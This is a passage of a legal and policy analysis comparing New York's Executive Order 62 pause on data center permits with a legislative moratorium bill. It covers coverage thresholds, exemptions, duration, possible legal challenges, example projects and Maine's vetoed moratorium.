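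According to Davis Polk, the order's definition also refers to centers that have backup power, specialized cooling or cybersecurity systems, and provide data storage, cloud computing or content delivery around the clock. Almost any commercial data center fits that description. A cryptocurrency mine might not, because it stores nothing for customers and may shut down when electricity is expensive, but the bill would probably cover it.

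The governor's order treats a group of facilities on contiguous sites as one data center (Phillips Lytle, 2026), so a developer could not avoid it by putting two 30 MW buildings on adjoining lots. The bill combines buildings only at "the same site", but each of these buildings would be large enough for the bill to cover on its own.

The order exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, as well as Empire AI, a consortium of public and private universities that share computers for research. The bill's exemptions are much narrower, although DLA Piper describes both the order and the bill as having these exemptions. The New York State Senate print of the bill exempts manufacturing and the research facilities of public institutions, and it does not mention medical care, education or Empire AI. A private university's 60 MW research cluster would be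 exempt from the order but probably not from the bill.

An AI company might argue that a center for training experimental models is also "primarily used for research." DEC would have good reason to reject that argument, because the governor issued the order in response to the growth of large AI data centers.

### Which permits the order pauses

The order pauses only discretionary approvals, which DEC can use its judgment to refuse or grant with conditions. Davis Polk concludes that registrations and coverage under existing general permits "still have a clear path forward". Davis Wright Tremaine lists stormwater permits among those the order may pause. Both descriptions can be right, because most builders use DEC's general stormwater permit but some projects need an individual one.

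This limit could matter more than the 50 MW threshold. The Lansing project is far above 50 MW, but the order might not delay it unless it needs a wetlands permit or some other discretionary approval. The bill, by contrast, would block its stormwater letter and any fuel registration. DEC could bring the project under the order by requiring an individual stormwater permit, which its rules allow in some circumstances.

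The order affects STAMP more, because the project probably needs an air permit and its applications were still incomplete in mid-July. The order exempts only applications that DEC had deemed complete before 14 July. Under the state's environmental review rules, an application for a project that may cause significant harm is normally incomplete until the agency in charge accepts a draft environmental impact statement, so many large projects would have missed that date.

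### How long the order lasts

The order lasts until DPS submits a final generic environmental impact statement and accompanying findings, with no one-year limit. Davis Wright Tremaine finds no deadline for that work, and neither does Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026).

On the day of the signing, Axios reported that the pause would last "up to one year", which is best understood as the administration's target. The pause would last as long as DPS took, whether eight months or two years, unless the governor changed the order.

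In November, DPS was still at an early stage of the study, and critics were disputing the draft list of subjects. The remaining steps are a final list, a draft statement, public comments, a hearing, the final statement and the findings.

State rules require at least 30 days for comments on a draft statement and at least 10 days between the final statement and the findings. To finish by 14 July 2027, DPS would need to publish its draft by about 4 June, even if it needed no time for revisions. If it allowed the 120 days of comments that legislators have requested, it would have to publish the draft by about 6 March. That would be only three weeks after DPS staff's proposals on grid connection and cost rules are due, and the study is supposed to cover changes to those rules.

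DPS has worked at that speed before. It published a draft generic statement on reforming the state's electricity industry in October 2014 and the final version in February 2015. The data center study may take longer because it also has to cover water and noise, which are outside the department's usual work. One year is possible, but July 2027 is not a reliable date for developers to plan around.

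### What else the governor has started

The order also directs state agencies to prepare policies that overlap with the bill's lasting rules. It gave DPS 60 days to form a working group on connecting data centers to the grid. DPS must also consider a New York Grid Acceleration Fund, which would take contributions from data centers and could pay for grid improvements. DPS may also consider requiring data centers to fund new clean power plants or batteries for their own use.

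DEC has until 14 July 2027 to report on whether its water withdrawal rules need to change. That report would not itself create new limits, but DEC could propose them without waiting for the broader report that the bill orders.

Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency, had 60 days to write a Community Investment Framework to help towns negotiate with developers. According to Greenberg Traurig, the agency's outline suggests a contribution of $1 million for each megawatt of demand. A 60 MW center would contribute $60 million, or about $7 per megawatt-hour over 20 years if it used 80 percent of its peak on average.

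The bill sets no amount for community benefits, so the framework could provide more money. But the bill would require large data centers to pay, while under the framework a town would have to negotiate for the money. A small town that badly wanted a project might accept much less than $60 million.

In September, Hochul announced transparency, safety and incident reporting requirements for data center developers and operators, according to *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026). The RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI models, covers closely matching subjects, so the requirements may concern the companies running AI systems more than the buildings. Such requirements would not replace the bill's rules on electricity rates or construction wages.

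### The order and the bill side by side

| | Executive Order 62 | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 50 MW or more, including unused capacity | Peak demand of 20 MW or more for the moratorium |
| Approvals stopped | Discretionary DEC approvals for construction or expansion | All new DEC approvals |
| Exempt facilities | Mainly manufacturing, research, education or medical care | Manufacturing; research facilities of public institutions |
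| Exempt projects | Applications complete before 14 July 2026 | Construction started by the effective date; changes to existing approvals |
| End date | When DPS submits its final study and findings | One year after the bill becomes law |
| Study | DPS generic environmental impact statement, no deadline | DEC report within 18 months |
| Lasting rules | None for developers yet; agencies are to develop proposals | Rates, energy, hearings, community benefits and labor |
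| How to undo it | The governor can revoke or amend it | The Legislature would have to change the law |

Neither the bill nor the governor's order would stop towns and cities from issuing their own permits. A court could strike down all or part of either one, though the legal arguments would differ.

Challengers could argue that the order exceeds the governor's power. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers it unsettled whether the governor can suspend permit processing. In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), New York's highest court struck down an executive order that required many state employees to disclose their finances, because the governor had gone beyond what the Legislature had authorized. A developer could make a similar argument here, since state law sets deadlines for DEC to act on applications and the order directs DEC to hold those applications.

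The state could answer that the governor supervises DEC and that the order only delays decisions while another agency completes a study that state law allows. That argument is reasonable for a short pause but weakens as the delay grows. The bill would avoid the problem because the Legislature can change the deadlines it created, although the bill does not expressly suspend them.

### How two projects would fare

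Suppose the bill becomes law on 15 December 2026, when two developers have planned data centers but not started construction. One plans a 30 MW center on open land. The other plans a 60 MW center and has an air permit application that DEC found complete in June 2026.

The order does not apply to the 30 MW center, so DEC could approve it before 15 December if the application was ready. After that date, the bill would bar DEC from issuing new approvals for a year. The developer would also have to hold a public hearing.

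The 60 MW center is large enough to fall under the order, but its air permit application is exempt because it was complete before 14 July. The bill has no exemption for complete applications. If DEC had not issued the permit by 15 December, the developer would have to wait until 15 December 2027, like the developer of the 30 MW center.

There may be few projects in the second developer's position. DEC normally has 90 days after an application is complete to decide on a major project without a hearing, so a decision on an application complete by 13 July would have been due by about 11 October. Projects that need a hearing or a long environmental review can take much longer.

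The order's exemption also applies to each application rather than to the whole project. If the second developer applied for a wetlands permit in August, DEC would have to hold that application even while it processed the air permit application.

The results are reversed if the 60 MW center has lawfully started construction but still needs a discretionary permit that it applied for in August. The bill would exempt the center because construction has started, but the order would still put its permit application on hold.

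### What would happen if both were in force

The bill does not mention Executive Order 62, and signing the bill would not automatically end the order. A developer of a data center of 50 MW or larger might therefore have to comply with both.

A new center without a complete application would have to wait for discretionary permits until the restrictions in both the bill and the governor's order had ended. If DPS finished in July 2027, the project would still have to wait until December under the bill. If DPS finished in March 2028, the project would have to wait under the order for three months after the bill's moratorium ended.

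At that point, the developer could argue that the Legislature had chosen a one-year pause and the governor could not lengthen it. DEC could answer that the bill only bars approvals for a year and does not guarantee them afterward. Hochul could avoid the dispute by revoking the order when she signed the bill, or by amending it to end on the same day as the bill's pause.

Revoking the whole order would also cancel the instructions that started the DPS study and the water review. An amendment that removed only the permit pause would let that work continue.

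The bill's moratorium would probably delay developers less than the governor's order, because DEC could keep reviewing applications during the year. The order requires DEC to set covered applications aside, so some of the review might not begin until the pause ends.

The state would also have two studies of the data center industry, both covering energy, water, air pollution, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. DEC's report would add farmland, electronic waste and public subsidies, while the DPS study would cover grid connections and who pays for them in more detail.

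DPS's study alone would not satisfy the bill, because DEC would need its own draft, comment period and hearings. DEC could reuse DPS's figures, and the two agencies could hold joint hearings where their schedules allowed. They would need to agree on how many proposed data centers they expected developers to build, or the state could end up with two very different forecasts.

Only the DPS study could reduce the review that later projects need, but it is unlikely to make DEC's report redundant because the bill requires much more detail about existing data centers.

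### The earlier three-year bill

The February moratorium bill, S9144, would have stopped far more permits than either the June bill or the order. Senator Liz Krueger led it in the Senate, and Assemblymember Anna Kelles championed the three-year pause in the Assembly.

The New York State Senate text of S9144 barred the state, local governments and public benefit corporations from issuing new permits for "siting, construction, or commencement of operation". It had no exemption for projects under construction. For example, a company with a nearly finished 30 MW data center might have had to leave it empty for more than three years if it still needed the town's certificate of occupancy, which allows people to use a building.

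The pause depended on new rules as well as a study. The Department of Environmental Conservation would have had to adopt regulations to reduce energy use, pollution, noise and water consumption, and to require some renewable energy and storage. The Public Service Commission would have had to report on utility rates within 18 months and, after at least three years, order data centers to pay the costs they caused.

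The June bill shortens the pause but puts many of the rules directly into law, including separate utility rates and minimum shares of renewable electricity. For pollution, noise and water use, however, it drops the mandatory DEC regulations and requires only recommendations for new rules.

This trade is reasonable for supporters who care most about electricity costs, because they would not have to wait three years for the PSC to act. It is worse for people worried about a noisy data center next door, because S9144 guaranteed regulations before permits resumed, while the June bill would let DEC approve the center before finishing its report.

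Like S9144, the governor's order ties the end of the pause to a study. But it does not require new regulations before the pause ends, and it has no three-year minimum.

### Maine's bill and the governor's veto

Maine's Legislature passed a moratorium bill, LD 307, in April 2026, two months before New York's. It also used a 20 MW threshold, but it would have stopped local permits as well as state ones. *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* barred municipalities and state agencies from accepting applications before 1 November 2027.

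Broadband Breakfast describes Maine's moratorium as lasting 18 months. That is about right counting from the Legislature's vote, but the pause could have been shorter because Maine laws normally take effect 90 days after the legislative session ends, unless lawmakers pass them as emergency measures.

Under Maine's bill, a 13-member council would have studied where to put data centers and reported by 1 February 2027, according to the governor's veto message (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). Lawmakers would then have had nine months to act on the report before permits resumed. New York's bill instead lets permits resume six months before DEC's final report is due.

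| Measure | When the study is due | When permits can resume |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 62 | No deadline | When DPS submits the study and findings |
| June bill | Within 18 months | After one year |
| S9144 | At least 18 months after becoming law | After new regulations and PSC orders, at least three years and three months |
| Maine's LD 307 | 1 February 2027 | 1 November 2027 |

Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed LD 307 on 24 April because it did not exempt a data center project at a former paper mill in Jay. Mills supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill with that exemption, according to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. She argued that the project had strong support in the town and the surrounding region.

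New York's bill addresses part of that objection by exempting construction that has already started. The exemption would not help a popular project that had not broken ground. STAMP, for instance, has support from the county's development agency but would have to wait.

New York's bill also had more legislative support than Maine's. It narrowly exceeded two-thirds in both houses in June. The Maine bill's backers were well short of the two-thirds they needed to override the veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

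The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) lists 15 states, including Maine and New York, where legislators had proposed moratoriums by 8 June 2026. A Georgia proposal would stop local governments from permitting data centers of any size until December 2028.

### Whether the order is enough

Hochul's staff told Axios that she used an executive order to act as quickly as possible while continuing to negotiate with lawmakers. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes the bill as "already on her desk" at the time, but the Legislature had not delivered it to her.

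Speed is a good reason to issue an order while negotiations continue, but a weaker reason not to sign the bill as passed, because the bill would also have started its moratorium immediately. Hochul could have asked legislative leaders to deliver it in June. The staff's concern about the bill's complicated policy questions better explains the delay.

The order fits Hochul's preference for local decisions, also reported in the Washington Examiner's *New York on track to pass yearlong data center ban*, better than S9144 would have. The order leaves local permits alone and gives towns a framework for negotiating. The June bill also leaves local permits alone, but differs more from the order in that it would make community benefits mandatory.

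At the signing, Hochul said that progress should not bring higher utility bills, damage to the water supply or noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). The bill's sponsors share those aims but disagree with her about whether an order and future agency decisions are enough to achieve them.

Kelles said the order "begins an important process" but that signing the bill would put many protections into law (French, 2026, *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules*). This is the sponsors' best argument, because a later governor could revoke the order in a day, and the order does not itself require data centers to pay higher rates, buy renewable electricity or use contractors who pay prevailing wages.

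*Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill* reports that Gonzalez has emphasized the bill's broader reach. Data centers of 20 to 50 MW probably account for only a small share of the power that developers have requested. The bill's broader coverage of permits may matter more, especially in Lansing, where the order might not stop a local project. *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* reports that about 200 people rallied for the bill there.

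Hochul could get some of the bill's results without signing it. The PSC can create special electricity rates under its existing powers, and DEC can tighten its water rules. She would almost certainly need legislation to impose new wage requirements on private construction or a binding renewable electricity requirement on all data centers of 5 MW or more.

French reported in July that lawmakers wanted Hochul to sign "elements" of the bill, which leaves room for a compromise. A chapter amendment could raise the moratorium's threshold to 50 MW to match the order, or remove the moratorium and keep the lasting rules. If the drafters raised the threshold by changing the definition of "large data center" rather than changing only the moratorium's threshold, centers between 20 and 50 MW would also be exempt from the hearings, the separate utility rates and the community payments.
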